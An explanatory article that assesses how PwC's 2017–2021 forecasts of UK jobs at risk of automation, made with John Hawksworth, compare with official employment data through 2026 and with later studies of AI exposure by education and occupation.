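# How John Hawksworth's PwC automation forecasts have held up since 2018

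## The PwC forecasts of 2017 to 2021 and how they were made

John Hawksworth spent 34 years at PwC, the accounting and consulting group, and was its UK chief economist until he retired in May 2020, according to PwC's *Reflections on the UK economy with John Hawksworth* (2020). In March 2017 he and Richard Berriman, a machine learning specialist at the firm, estimated that up to 30% of UK jobs could be at high risk of automation by the early 2030s. In February 2018 they and Saloni Goel extended the work to 29 countries and divided the expected automation into three waves. Hawksworth and Yuval Fertig forecast job losses and gains in July 2018. He was also on the PwC team that revised the estimates in an August 2021 report for the UK business department.

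In the 2017 and 2018 publications, a job is at "high risk of automation" if PwC's model gives it a probability above 70% of being automatable. The label describes what technology could do with the job. Hawksworth and his co-authors expected actual losses to be smaller and new jobs to roughly offset them, so the 30% was not a forecast of unemployment.

### Two earlier estimates: 47% and 9%

PwC's method goes back to *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), an Oxford University study that estimated the probability of computerisation for 702 detailed US occupations. At a workshop, machine learning specialists labelled 70 of these occupations as automatable or not, based on whether the tasks of the job could be "sufficiently specified, conditional on the availability of big data" for state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment to perform them. Frey and Osborne then trained a Gaussian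 process classifier on the 70 labels. It estimated how likely each of the 702 occupations was to be automatable by comparing its description in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, with those of the labelled occupations. Occupations with a probability above 70% accounted for about 47% of US employment.

Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same probability of automation. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn objected to this in a 2016 OECD working paper, arguing that automation takes over tasks and that two people with the same job title may do quite different tasks. They estimated a risk for each worker by combining Frey and Osborne's probabilities with data from PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills, in which workers report what they do at work. They found that 9% of jobs in the US and 10% in the UK were at high risk.

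Both studies relied on the same expert judgements. The fall from 47% to 9% seemed to PwC too large to be explained only by the move from occupations to tasks, although that move might well lower the estimate.

### PwC's model

For PwC's *Will robots steal our jobs?* (2017), Berriman and Hawksworth first rebuilt the data set that Arntz and colleagues had used, which meant matching Frey and Osborne's occupations to those in the PIAAC survey. Frey and Osborne's occupations follow a detailed US classification, while PIAAC uses broader international groups, so one worker in the survey can correspond to several US occupations. For example, a nursing professional in PIAAC might be a registered nurse, a nurse anaesthetist or a nurse midwife. The data set includes all three possibilities, each with a starting weight of one third. Arntz and colleagues had adjusted such weights by repeatedly predicting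 the automation scores and shifting the weights according to the errors.

PwC reproduced that procedure and its low result. It then kept the procedure only for the weights and built its own classifier, with additional data on the worker and the job, including education and training. PwC recalibrated the model on US data and applied it to the other countries. The estimated share of jobs at high risk was 38% in the US, 35% in Germany, 30% in the UK and 21% in Japan.

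For its 29-country study of February 2018, PwC used a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that each classify a worker as "automatable" or "not automatable". The worker's probability of being automatable is the share of trees that classify them that way. PwC's *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on UK Employment* (2021) explains that PwC trained the forest directly on Frey and Osborne's yes-or-no labels. Arntz and colleagues had instead fitted their model to the probabilities produced by Frey and Osborne's model, and so carried over any errors in it. PwC then reported the share of workers with a probability above 70%, weighting them so that the survey represented the workforce.

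Education strongly influenced this model's estimates. In the 2017 results, 44% of UK jobs in wholesale and retail were at high risk, against 17% in health and social work, although the two sectors had a broadly similar mix of tasks. The main difference was in the education the jobs required. In health and social care, 33% of workers had degrees, against 15% in wholesale and retail. When PwC later ranked the variables in its forest by importance, the education that a job requires came first, ahead of the time a worker spends reading books or planning other people's activities. The low risk for graduates therefore largely reflected the experts' view of graduate occupations, which the model applied to individual workers. Its accuracy depended on their judgement of what would be hard for computers to do, and later studies of AI exposure found the opposite pattern.

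### Why a better fit puts more jobs at risk

PwC's explanation for the gap between 9% and 38% concerns the threshold for high risk, a probability of automation above 70%. In an invented example, 40 out of 100 workers are in occupations that experts have labelled automatable. A weak model uses only one fact about each worker, whether the job involves a lot of form-filling. Of the 50 workers who fill in forms, 30 are in automatable occupations, so the model gives each of the 50 a probability of 60%. Of the other 50, ten are in automatable occupations, so each gets 20%. Nobody is above 70%, so the model classes no jobs as high risk.

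Now suppose the model also includes whether the job requires a degree. Twenty of the form-fillers need no degree, and 18 of them are in automatable occupations, so their probability rises to 90%. Of the remaining 30 form-fillers, 12 are in automatable occupations, so their probability drops to 40%. The model now classes 20% of jobs as high risk. The labels, the jobs and the average probability of 40% are unchanged. The high-risk share changes only because the model separates the workers better, which moves some of them from the middle of the probability range to above the high-risk threshold.

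PwC tested this on the real data by running the Arntz model with three sets of variables, each more predictive than the last. With the weakest set, most jobs clustered in the middle of the scale. As the fit improved, more jobs moved towards the two ends, and the share above 70% grew. PwC concluded that the 9% was mostly "an artefact" of the method. It partly agreed with Arntz and colleagues, though, because its own US figure, which accounted for individual tasks, was still below Frey and Osborne's 47%.

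The statistical argument looks right, and it is a good reason not to treat the 9% as the cautious, realistic figure, but it gives less support to the 38%. A "more predictive" model here is one that better reproduces the experts' labels, which nobody in 2017 could check against actual job losses. If the experts were wrong about an occupation, such a model would repeat their mistake with more confidence. In 2021, PwC also suggested that the low estimates may describe the jobs that will be automated first, because a weak model puts only the most clear-cut cases above 70%.

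### Three waves and their dates

The 2017 estimate had a single date, the early 2030s, which PwC took over from its reading of Frey and Osborne. The question put to the Oxford experts had no date in it at all. PwC's *Will robots really steal our jobs?*, the report of February 2018, replaced the single date with three overlapping waves:

- The algorithm wave, to the early 2020s, covers simple computation and the analysis of structured data. PwC expected finance to feel it most, with 8% of the sector's jobs at high risk across the 29 countries.
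- The augmentation wave, to the late 2020s, covers clerical tasks such as filling in forms and exchanging information, and robots in controlled settings such as warehouses. PwC also expected a "decreased need for many programming languages" as machines took over repeatable programming.
- The autonomy wave, to the mid-2030s, covers physical work and problem solving in changing surroundings, above all driving.

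PwC estimated when each wave would arrive by running its model under scenarios that varied how automatable the labelled tasks and occupations were. It combined the results with feedback from a computable general equilibrium model, which simulates how firms, households and markets adjust, in this case to the spread of AI. Together these produced a path of automation for each group of workers from 2018 to 2037. The technical annex describes this step in two sentences and gives no equations, so a reader cannot trace why automation rises when it does for a given group. The dates are the least certain part of the forecast, and PwC warns in the annex against reading the results as "precise point estimates for particular future years".

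The table gives the main estimates. The split by sex comes from the summary PwC issued with the research, and the other rows come from the report. Each column includes the earlier waves.

| Share of existing jobs at high risk of automation | Algorithm wave (to early 2020s) | Augmentation wave (to late 2020s) | Autonomy wave (to mid-2030s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All UK jobs | 2% | 20% | 30% |
| UK women | 4% | 23% | 26% |
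| UK men | 1% | 17% | 34% |
| Clerical workers, 29 countries | 10% | 49% | 54% |

In the forecast, women are affected more at first because more of them do clerical work. Men overtake them in the third wave, when driving and much factory work become automatable. The table's most distinctive forecast is for clerical work, where 39 of the 54 percentage points arrive in the 2020s and hardly any after that. The first wave covers only two per cent of UK jobs, about 650,000 at the 2018 level of employment, which would be hard to pick out in official employment figures even if every one of those jobs had gone.

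PwC's long-run UK estimates were 47% for workers with low qualifications (GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16, or less), 35% for those with medium qualifications and 12% for graduates. PwC said the graduate figure was low because graduates adapt more easily to new technology and more of them hold senior posts that still need someone to exercise judgement and supervise the machines.

The model's omissions matter as much to any test of it as what it included. In PwC's podcast *How will automation impact jobs?* (2017), Hawksworth was asked about legal obstacles and the cost of replacing workers, and said that this was "not something that is directly captured by this model". He gave the example of a self-driving lorry that still carried a human as a safeguard until regulators and the public were content to do without one. PwC had also pointed to an obstacle peculiar to Britain at the time. Real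 wages had been weak, and the labour market was flexible and open to workers from the EU, so many firms could expand more cheaply and with less risk by hiring people than by buying untried machines.

### From jobs at risk to jobs lost and gained

PwC's *What will be the net impact of AI and related technologies* (July 2018) tried to quantify those obstacles and the new jobs for the years 2017 to 2037. Hawksworth and Fertig multiplied the 30% of jobs at high risk by two thirds to allow for economic, legal and organisational barriers, and estimated that automation would displace 20% of existing jobs, or 7.0 million.

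To estimate job creation, PwC started from its earlier estimate that AI could raise UK output by around 10% by 2030, from which it calculated that AI would account for 46% of the country's long-run growth. With growth of just under 2% a year, AI's contribution would be about 0.9 percentage points, which compounds to nearly 20% over two decades. PwC then assumed that jobs would rise by the same percentage as output, because the displacement figure already included the labour that AI saves. This produced an estimate of 7.2 million new jobs and a net gain of 169,000.

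PwC forecast large shifts between sectors despite the near-balance overall, with a net gain of 22% in health and social work and net losses of 25% in manufacturing and 22% in transport and storage. The overall balance depends heavily on the two-thirds factor, a judgement that PwC called "reasonable" but did not base on measurement. A factor of three quarters would have raised displacement to about 7.9 million jobs and turned the small net gain into a net loss of some 700,000. PwC acknowledged the uncertainty and ran optimistic and pessimistic scenarios alongside the central one. The forecast is best read as roughly no net change in total jobs.

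### The 2021 revision

In 2019, every estimate in this line of work was still based on the 2013 judgments of a group of specialists in Oxford. PwC therefore held its own workshop that July for the business department's study. Thirteen experts voted on the same 70 occupations. The participants included economists, AI researchers, trade union staff and Hawksworth.

PwC also changed the question, first asking the experts whether digital technologies available within 20 years could automate all or most of the tasks in a job. If they said yes, it asked when adoption would be wide enough to produce the same output with fewer than half of the people then in the occupation. The options were 5 years, 10, 20 or more. Their answers now covered the obstacles that the 2018 forecast had handled with a single multiplier.

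A majority expected adoption on that scale in 6 of the 70 occupations within five years, in 23 within ten and in 37 within twenty. They agreed with the 2013 panel on whether automation was technically possible in 62 of the 70. Unlike the earlier panel, they thought the work of flight attendants, waiters and concierges could be automated and that of surveyors could not. PwC trained its random forest separately on the labels for each horizon. It estimated that automation could displace around 7% of existing UK jobs (roughly 2.2 million) over 5 years, 18% (roughly 6 million) over 10 and just under 30% (roughly 9 million) over 20.

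The near-term figure of 7% depends heavily on how much agreement PwC required among the experts. When it required a two-thirds majority instead of a simple one, only meter readers and switchboard operators still counted as automatable within five years, and the figure fell almost to zero. The longer-term figures fell by about a third. The new study made a more modest claim about the net effect than the July 2018 forecast did. It assumed that job creation would equal displacement and concentrated on who would gain and lose.

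The 2021 report gives its three horizons in years but doesn't state when they start. They end in 2024, 2029 and 2039 if counted from the workshop, and two years later if counted from publication. Counted from the workshop, the 18% by 2029 is close to the 20% that PwC forecast in 2018 for the late 2020s. The 7% for 2024 is roughly on a straight line from 2% in the early 2020s to 20% in the late 2020s. The long-run share also hardly changed, but its date moved later. In March 2017 PwC placed the 30% in the early 2030s, and in February 2018 it moved this to the mid-2030s. The July 2018 forecast ran to 2037, and the longest horizon in the 2021 report ends in 2039 at the earliest.

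PwC's headline figures for 2018 and 2021 were similar but measured different things. In July 2018, PwC estimated that 30% of jobs were at high risk and discounted this to 20% displaced. In 2021 it treated the full figure of nearly 30% as jobs that AI could displace, because its experts had already considered adoption. Its estimate of long-run displacement had therefore risen by about half.

PwC asked readers to focus on "broad directional trends" rather than the particular numbers. In the study, it assumed that AI would automate specific tasks or clusters of tasks, and it excluded general-purpose AI because it thought this very unlikely within 20 years. The team had done most of its analysis by the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. As of December 2026, only the algorithm wave and the five-year estimate have reached their forecast dates; the forecast for the augmentation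 wave runs to the end of the decade.

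## What official employment figures show

Official statistics record how many people work and in which industries, but not how many jobs a machine could do, so they can't directly test PwC's estimate that 30% of UK jobs were at high risk. If all of the roughly 650,000 jobs in its first wave had gone over five years, losses would have averaged 130,000 a year. That is less than the sampling margin on a single official estimate of total jobs, which is about 200,000 either way, and less than the growth in employment of nearly 400,000 in the year to spring 2018, according to CBI and Pertemps' *Labour market update July 2018* (2018), a digest of official data by an employers' group and a recruitment agency. PwC's forecasts of which sectors, occupations and workers automation would affect first are easier to test.

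### Total employment since 2018

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) has two main measures of employment. The Labour Force Survey estimates the number of people in work from a survey of households. The workforce jobs series relies mostly on data from employers and counts a person with two jobs twice. Both measures rose, and unemployment fell, over the years when the algorithm wave was due. According to ONS (2018), 32.3 million people were in work in January to March 2018 and unemployment was 4.2%. There were 35.1 million workforce jobs in December 2017. By August to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, employment had risen to 32.8 million and unemployment had fallen to 3.7%, according to CBI and Pertemps' *Labour market update December 2022* (2022). Workforce jobs reached 36.4 million in December 2022, which ONS (2023) described as a record.

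The labour market has weakened since then. ONS (2026) put unemployment at 4.9% in May to July 2026, and EconoTimes' *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September* (2026) gives the latest figure, 4.6% for July to September. There were 36.7 million workforce jobs in June 2026, 1.6 million more than at the end of 2017, but most of the growth came before 2023. The household survey suggests faster growth, with 34.3 million people in work in the three months to November 2025, according to Dichosa's *UK Employment Rises More Than Expected* (2026). Part of that rise is statistical, because the ONS has improved the survey since January 2024 and now gets more responses from people in work. Tax records, which the ONS considers the most reliable count of employees, show a fall of 101,000 in the year to July 2026. ONS's *Labour market overview, UK* (2026), published in October,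 called the labour market "broadly flat" and reported that smaller firms blamed higher labour costs for not recruiting.

Other breaks in the data make long comparisons approximate. When the ONS reweighted the household survey, it created a break in the workforce jobs series between December 2018 and March 2019. The job counts it published in early 2023 predate the reweighting. For September 2023, the ONS had no survey data on self-employment, so it projected the figure.

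The pandemic also caused changes about as large as those PwC expected from the algorithm wave. In December 2022 there were 536,000 fewer self-employment jobs than three years earlier, while employee jobs were up by 1.25 million. The effect of Brexit is harder to separate from that of automation. PwC had argued in 2017 that access to EU workers made hiring cheaper than automating. On that reasoning, the end of free movement at the end of 2020 should have encouraged automation. But it also changed the supply of labour to whole sectors, independently of technology.

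### Sector jobs and the 2037 forecasts

In July 2018, PwC forecast how many jobs AI would create and displace in each sector by 2037, both as numbers and as percentages of that sector's 2017 jobs. Dividing the number by the percentage gives each sector's approximate size in 2017. The table compares these sizes with official job counts for December 2022 and for March 2026 (ONS, 2026).

| Sector | Jobs in 2017, implied by PwC (millions) | December 2022 (millions) | March 2026 (millions) | Change, 2017 to 2026 | PwC net forecast for 2037 |
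|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and social work | 4.36 | 4.68 | 5.09 | +17% | +22% |
| Professional, scientific and technical | 3.08 | 3.42 | 3.49 | +13% | +16% |
| Information and communication | 1.45 | 1.65 | 1.58 | +9% | +8% |
| Education | 2.94 | 3.03 | 3.14 | +7% | +6% |
| Accommodation and food | 2.35 | 2.62 | 2.61 | +11% | +6% |
| Administrative and support services | 3.05 | 3.08 | 3.00 | −2% | −1% |
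| Wholesale and retail | 4.96 | 4.89 | 4.63 | −7% | −3% |
| Construction | 2.36 | 2.26 | 2.32 | −2% | −3% |
| Finance and insurance | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.11 | −3% | −7% |
| Public administration and defence | 1.49 | 1.65 | 1.79 | +20% | −18% |
| Transport and storage | 1.78 | 1.95 | 1.92 | +8% | −22% |
| Manufacturing | 2.72 | 2.64 | 2.48 | −9% | −25% |

Ten of the twelve sectors have moved in the direction PwC forecast, but in three of them, administrative services, construction and finance, the change is no bigger than the sampling margin. Seven sectors therefore clearly match the forecast, while transport and public administration clearly do not.

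Much of this apparently good record required no view about AI. Manufacturing and mining fell from 26.4% of UK jobs in 1978 to 7.8% at the end of 2017, and PwC described its manufacturing forecast as "continuing a long-established trend". Anyone who had extended past trends would have got manufacturing right and, so far, done better than PwC on transport. The transport sector had added 241,000 jobs in the three years to March 2018, partly because of online shopping, according to *The labour market is the king of good news* (2018), an article from Make UK, the manufacturers' trade body.

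The timing of the growth also suggests causes other than AI. PwC expected AI's effects to follow an S-curve, small for several years and then much larger. Yet health and social work has already grown by 17%, more than three quarters of the gain that PwC expected AI to bring over two decades. The sector added 244,000 jobs between December 2019 and December 2022, a period dominated by the pandemic. PwC forecast only AI's effect on jobs in each sector, whereas the official counts include changes from every cause, such as an ageing population's need for care.

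The transport forecast has not failed yet, because it was based partly on driverless vehicles, which PwC placed in the "autonomy wave" of the mid-2030s. It was also based on automated warehouses. The number of transport jobs reached a record in December 2022 and has hardly changed since.

PwC's forecast for public administration is a more serious miss. PwC expected pressure on public finances to lead the state to automate clerical tasks, with a net loss of 274,000 jobs by 2037. The sector has since gained about 300,000. PwC's 2021 report listed public administration among the sectors that would lose jobs in the "short to medium term", so the loss should have begun by now.

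Finance is the best test of the order in which PwC expected automation to affect sectors. In 2018 PwC expected finance to lose the largest share of its jobs by 2030, with transport, manufacturing and retail overtaking it by 2037. Finance jobs rose slightly during the algorithm wave and have fallen by about 7% since December 2022. They fell by 3.6% in the year to September 2025, the largest percentage drop of any industry, according to ONS (2026). PwC may therefore prove right about 2030, even though the decline began later than the algorithm wave implied. Since 2017, however, manufacturing has lost a larger share of its jobs than finance.

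Information and communication also lost jobs in the year to March 2026. The 3.6% fall was the largest of any industry in percentage terms, though the industry still has more jobs than in 2017, as PwC forecast.

### Clerical work, women and men

PwC forecast that about half of clerical jobs would be at high risk of automation by the late 2020s. Industry counts are a poor test of this because clerks work in every industry. Finance and public administration both employ many clerks, and employment has fallen slightly in finance and grown by a fifth in public administration. Public administration could still have fewer clerks, because a government department can cut clerical posts while hiring other staff. Employment in administrative and support services has also fallen slightly, but that category includes cleaners, security guards and agency workers as well as clerks. Counts by occupation are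 also limited as a test, because the ONS adopted a new classification of occupations in 2021 and figures from before and after the change aren't directly comparable.

PwC estimated that 4% of women's jobs and 1% of men's were at high risk in the algorithm wave. In early 2018, 71.2% of working-age women and 80.0% of men were in work. If all the high-risk jobs had disappeared and nobody who lost one had found another, the employment rate would have dropped by nearly three percentage points for women, less than one for men, and almost two for both sexes together. The combined rate was 75.6% in both early 2018 and autumn 2022.

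The official figures rule out a large net loss of jobs, which PwC had not forecast. They don't show whether automation affected more women than men. The ONS noted in 2018 that a rising State Pension age was keeping more women in work in their early sixties. This could have hidden a modest loss of clerical jobs.

### The five-year estimate

PwC estimated in 2021 that automation could displace 7% of UK jobs within five years. Those five years have now passed, whether counted from the expert workshop or from publication.

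The growth in total jobs does not refute the estimate, because PwC assumed that new jobs would match the number displaced. Sector totals are also a weak test, because PwC expected most of the new jobs to appear in the same sectors as the old ones. Its July 2018 forecast projected that AI would displace 7.0 million jobs, but that the shrinking sectors would have a combined net loss of only 1.7 million. At that ratio, the 2.2 million displaced jobs in the five-year estimate would reduce employment in the shrinking sectors by only about 540,000.

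The official figures are consistent with a loss of that size. Between December 2022 and March 2026, the sectors that shrank lost a total of about 690,000 jobs, though revisions to the series make this a rough figure. Wholesale and retail lost 259,000 of those jobs. PwC had named it, along with finance and public administration, as a sector where net losses would come early. But the ONS attributed all of the sector's fall in the year to March 2026 to self-employment jobs, and if shops were replacing their staff with machines, we would expect employee jobs to fall. In manufacturing, employee jobs made up most of that year's fall.

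The five-year estimate is therefore unconfirmed. These statistics could not have confirmed it, because they record only the net change in jobs in each industry, from all causes combined. They are equally consistent with PwC's stricter count of the expert votes, which cut the 7% to almost nothing. They are also consistent with PwC's statement that the effects "may be relatively small over the next five years".

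### Following occupations over time

A better test is to track employment in occupations that researchers have already rated for automation risk. Georgieff and Milanez did this for 21 countries from 2012 to 2019 in their OECD paper *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021). They used risk ratings from an earlier OECD study by Nedelkoska and Quintini, whose approach PwC described as broadly similar to its own. Employment grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and by 18% in low-risk ones.

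Occupations rated as higher risk grew more slowly but did not shrink overall, which gives some support to the method behind PwC's forecasts. Total employment rose in every country, and it rose faster where the average risk had been higher in 2012. Workers with little education became more concentrated in high-risk occupations, but their employment rate did not fall relative to that of other groups, largely because there were fewer such workers. The study can't isolate automation as the cause of the slower growth, since trade and changes in consumer demand also affect which occupations expand.

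In *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (2022), published by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Handel examined whether job losses were speeding up in occupations that other writers had cited as threatened by robots and AI. He compared past employment in these occupations and the bureau's projections with longer trends, and found no general acceleration. His list was short and consisted of well-known examples, so it cannot represent the whole workforce. His result is compatible with the OECD's, because high-risk occupations can lag behind others for decades without new technology making them lag further.

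### The dispute over new jobs

PwC forecast no net change in jobs, arguing that new technology had repeatedly destroyed some occupations but raised incomes, and that people had spent the extra income on goods and services provided by other workers. In the 2021 report, PwC pointed out that the UK employment rate was higher at the end of 2019 than in any year from 1861 to 2018. It expected most of the new jobs to be in services that are hard to automate, such as health and personal care, and only a few to be in technology.

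In July 2018 PwC described a US study by Oxford Economics and Cisco as "relatively restrictive" for assuming in advance that job creation would cancel out displacement. PwC instead estimated the two separately. Three years later it made the same assumption itself, though it also tested scenarios in which job creation and displacement differed.

The futurist David Wood challenged the forecast within days of its release. In *Serious questions over PwC’s report on the impact of AI on jobs*, Wood (2018) asked why firms that faced more demand would hire people if they could buy more machines instead. PwC's answer depended on many tasks staying beyond the reach of automation. Wood accepted this for 2018 but doubted it for the next two decades. A reader replied to his post that their company planned to use AI in its warehouse so that it could grow without adding staff. Nobody there would lose a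 job, so a count of displaced workers would not include the jobs that the company did not create.

Wood also objected that PwC treated future AI as a simple extension of the AI of 2018. Deep learning had improved unexpectedly fast from about 2012, and he thought it irresponsible to leave out the possibility of further leaps. Generative AI has since gone far beyond the systems PwC had in mind, which supports his criticism. His third objection was to PwC's one-third discount for barriers to adoption. He argued that social and economic pressures can also speed adoption up, for example when foreign rivals automate first and domestic firms have to catch up.

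Based on its forecast, PwC recommended both training and a stronger safety net, with more emphasis on training. Wood thought the safety net should get more emphasis, because retraining would be of little use if machines could also do the new jobs.

Workforce jobs have risen by 1.6 million since the end of 2017. This is consistent with PwC's forecast, but it is weak evidence against Wood, because neither of them expected a large change in total employment this early. Wood expected AI to progress "slowly, and then quickly", and PwC's S-curve also put most of the effect in the later years.

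## Why later studies found graduates more exposed to AI

PwC expected automation to affect graduates least and workers with low qualifications most. Most later studies of AI rank these groups in the opposite order. They measure exposure, which is the degree to which AI could do or speed up the tasks in a job, whether it replaces the worker or helps. A highly exposed job can still be secure, so these studies can't show who will lose work, and PwC's forecast on that question runs until the mid-2030s. But they do test PwC's view of which kinds of work the technology could do.

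### The reversal began before ChatGPT

Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published a report on automation of all kinds in January 2019 and one on AI alone that November. The first (Muro, Maxim and Whiton, 2019) put the average automation potential of occupations that require a bachelor's degree at 24%, against 55% for other occupations. The second, *What jobs are affected by AI?* (Muro, Whiton and Maxim, 2019), found that better-educated workers were more exposed to AI.

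The January report relied on expert assessments by the McKinsey Global Institute, whereas the November report used scores from a new method. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (Webb, 2019) compared the text of patents with the task descriptions in O*NET, the US occupational database that Frey and Osborne had also used. Webb identified 16,400 AI patents by keywords such as "neural network" and extracted 8,000 verb-object pairs, such as "diagnose disease". O*NET lists interpreting tests to diagnose patients' conditions among a doctor's tasks, so a doctor's work overlaps with patents that mention diagnosing disease. An occupation scores higher the more often its tasks match the patents and the more important those tasks are to the job.

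Webb applied the same method to other technologies. Low-wage jobs were most exposed to robots, middle-wage jobs to software and high-wage jobs to AI.

Muro and colleagues then averaged Webb's AI scores by workers' education. The scores are standardised, so zero is the average occupation and one is a standard deviation above it. Workers with a bachelor's degree scored 0.21 and those with a postgraduate degree 0.15, against 0.04 for high-school graduates and 0.00 for people who had not finished high school. Scores varied much more between occupations, from 3.03 for market research analysts and 1.96 for computer programmers to −1.37 for restaurant cooks. A standardised score has no true zero, so the ratio of 0.21 to 0.04 does not mean that workers with a bachelor's degree were five times as exposed as high-school graduates.

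Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans reached a similar result by another route. Their AI Occupational Exposure index, published in 2021, starts from ten applications of AI, including image recognition, translation and language modelling. Paid online workers rated how closely each application relates to each of 52 human abilities in O*NET, such as written expression or stamina. Adding an ability's ten ratings gives its exposure, *A*. The index then averages the exposure of all 52 abilities, giving more weight to those that an occupation uses at a high level (*L*) and that are important to it (*I*):

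exposure of an occupation = Σ(*A* × *L* × *I*) ÷ Σ(*L* × *I*)

Professional and managerial jobs come out highest because they depend mostly on cognitive abilities.

The Department for Education's *The impact of AI on UK jobs and training* (2023) applied these ratings to British occupations. Management consultants, financial managers and accountants were the most exposed, and sports players and roofers the least. The study also found that, among employees aged 23 to 30 in 2018–19, those with degrees typically worked in more exposed jobs than those whose highest qualification was at A-level standard. Employees with postgraduate economics degrees had an average exposure score of 1.26, compared with −0.74 for those with basic further-education qualifications in building and construction. The ratings predate ChatGPT, although the study appeared a year after its release.

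Erik Brynjolfsson and others developed a rubric for measuring jobs' exposure to machine learning in general. Well-paid jobs did not score higher on it, although later studies of language models found them more exposed.

### Exposure to language models

The best-known of those later studies came from three researchers with ties to OpenAI and one at the University of Pennsylvania. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, used a simple rule. A task is exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a worker needs for it without lowering the quality. They applied the rule to 19,265 tasks in 1,016 US occupations and calculated three scores for each occupation:

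- The lowest score, α, counts only tasks that a model could speed up by itself, through an interface such as ChatGPT.
- The middle score, β, adds tasks that would need extra software, but gives them half weight.
- The highest score, ζ, gives both kinds of task full weight.

Writers and authors, for example, scored 82.5% on β, which gives half weight to tasks that a model could speed up only with added software, and 100% on ζ, which gives those tasks full weight. These scores imply that a model alone could halve the time for 65% of their tasks, and that a model with added software could do so for the other 35%.

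Human raters and GPT-4 applied the rule separately. The human raters were the researchers, who rated the plainly physical activities, and annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. When exposure counted only what a model could do alone, the human and GPT-4 ratings matched 81% of the time, but their correlation was only 0.22. Most tasks were not exposed by this measure, so the ratings could match often even if they differed on which tasks were exposed. The correlation was 0.65 when extra software counted in full. The human raters knew language models well but knew little about many of the jobs, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that this could bias the results.

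*GPTs are GPTs* estimated that a language model alone could halve the time for about 15% of tasks, and that added software would raise this to between 47% and 56%. On its middle measure of exposure, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. In the version *Science* published in 2024, language models with simple interfaces could affect more than half the tasks in 1.8% of jobs. Adding current and likely future software raised that share to just over 46%.

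Exposure rose with education and, with many exceptions, with wages. On the human raters' middle score, exposure averaged 10% for occupations that need no formal qualification, 20% for those that need a high-school diploma and 47% for those that need a bachelor's degree, then fell slightly to 41% for those that need a doctorate or professional degree. The pattern was similar for job preparation, which includes experience and training as well as education. The share of workers in occupations with more than half their tasks exposed was zero at the lowest of five preparation levels, 35% at the fourth and 26% at the highest.

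Much of this rise in exposure with education depended on software that had yet to be written. When GPT-4 rated the effect of a model alone, exposure was 17% for occupations that need a bachelor's degree and 13% for those that need a high-school diploma. The human raters found a wider gap, with 23% and 9%. But their instructions described a model that could take in only about 2,000 words and had no facts from the past year. Current models can read much longer documents and search the web, so they can now do some tasks that the raters thought would need extra software.

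### Three jobs under both measures

The table compares PwC's 2018 median estimates for broad occupational groups in 29 countries with Eloundou and colleagues' middle scores for particular US occupations.

| Type of work | Jobs at high risk of automation by the mid-2030s | Exposure to language models |
|---|---|---|
| Machine operator | 64% (machine operators and assemblers, including drivers) | 0% (paving equipment operators) |
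| Clerk | 54% (clerical workers) | 95% (correspondence clerks, rated by GPT-4) |
| Professional writer | About 10% (professionals) | 82.5% (writers and authors, rated by people) |

Only the order of the rows can be compared, because the first column of figures shows a share of jobs and the second a weighted share of tasks. The last column exaggerates the contrast because its occupations are extreme cases. Paving equipment operators are among 34 occupations with no exposed tasks on any of the scores, and correspondence clerks and writers are both near the top of their lists. But the ranking of drivers does not depend on the choice of extreme cases. The Department for Education put lorry drivers and fork-lift truck drivers among the 20 British occupations least exposed to language models.

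The machine operator and the writer change places, while the clerk ranks high on both measures.

### Why the results differ

Later studies found graduates more exposed partly because they covered different technologies. PwC used "AI" as a collective term that included robots, drones and driverless vehicles. The raters for *GPTs are GPTs* had to imagine a worker with a language model, a laptop and no other physical tools, so they could not rate bricklaying as exposed. Webb's results are the best evidence of how much this matters. When he applied the same method to different technologies, the most exposed group moved from low-wage to high-wage jobs. *GPTs are GPTs* likewise found that occupations with high scores for robots tended to have low scores for language models.

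Manual work ranks lower in the later studies mostly because they assessed different technology. PwC's forecast for drivers and machine operators relied on robots and autonomous vehicles, so the low exposure of these workers in the later studies is not evidence against it.

The studies also measured different things. PwC's estimates are ultimately based on experts' judgements of whether machines could take over an occupation, whereas *GPTs are GPTs* bases exposure on the time needed for individual tasks. For example, a language model might halve the time a solicitor spends on drafting and research but be unable to appear in court or take responsibility for advice. The solicitor would then have a high exposure score, but an expert could still reasonably say that the job was not automatable.

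A study by the UN's International Labour Organization gives some idea of how much the findings depend on the question asked. It separated occupations that generative AI might largely automate from those where it would mainly assist the worker. When the Department for Education matched the results to British jobs, 16 occupations fell into the "high automation" group. Most were clerical or customer service jobs, such as bank clerks, bookkeepers, typists and call-centre staff. Authors and translators were also in the group, but solicitors, accountants and management consultants were not. Many graduate jobs therefore drop from the top of the ranking when the question is about replacement, even when the technology is generative AI. This suggests that the change of question explains much of the rise in graduates' ranking, but not all of it.

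The technology has also changed. PwC's 2018 report treated reading and writing as protection against automation. It estimated that literacy tasks took up nearly twice the average share of professionals' work, and included them among the tasks that made those jobs "less automatable". That assumption no longer holds now that language models can read and write. *GPTs are GPTs* found that occupations tended to be more exposed if writing and programming skills were important to them, and less exposed if science and critical thinking were.

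Human resources jobs show the effect. Webb studied AI patents that were largely about recognising patterns and making predictions, and human resources specialists scored slightly below average on his measure, at −0.21. But when the Department for Education ranked jobs by exposure to language models, human resources managers and administrators were both in the top 20.

The education gap also looks much larger for language models. In *GPTs are GPTs*, occupations that need a bachelor's degree scored 27 percentage points higher than those that need a high-school diploma, which is about 1.3 standard deviations of the scores across occupations. The equivalent gap in the Brookings report was 0.17 standard deviations. Some of this difference arises because Brookings grouped workers by their own education, and many graduates work in jobs that don't require a degree, which narrows the gap. But the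 spread of AI from prediction to language probably explains much of the increase.

PwC's 2021 report excluded general-purpose AI, by which it meant machines that could replicate all or most human functions. Language models can't do that, so PwC's assumption that AI would stay "narrow" has not failed outright. But a single model can draft, translate, summarise and program, and PwC's two categories made little allowance for a system that general. The report forecast that AI would create more jobs than it displaced for people with degrees, and the reverse for people with few qualifications.

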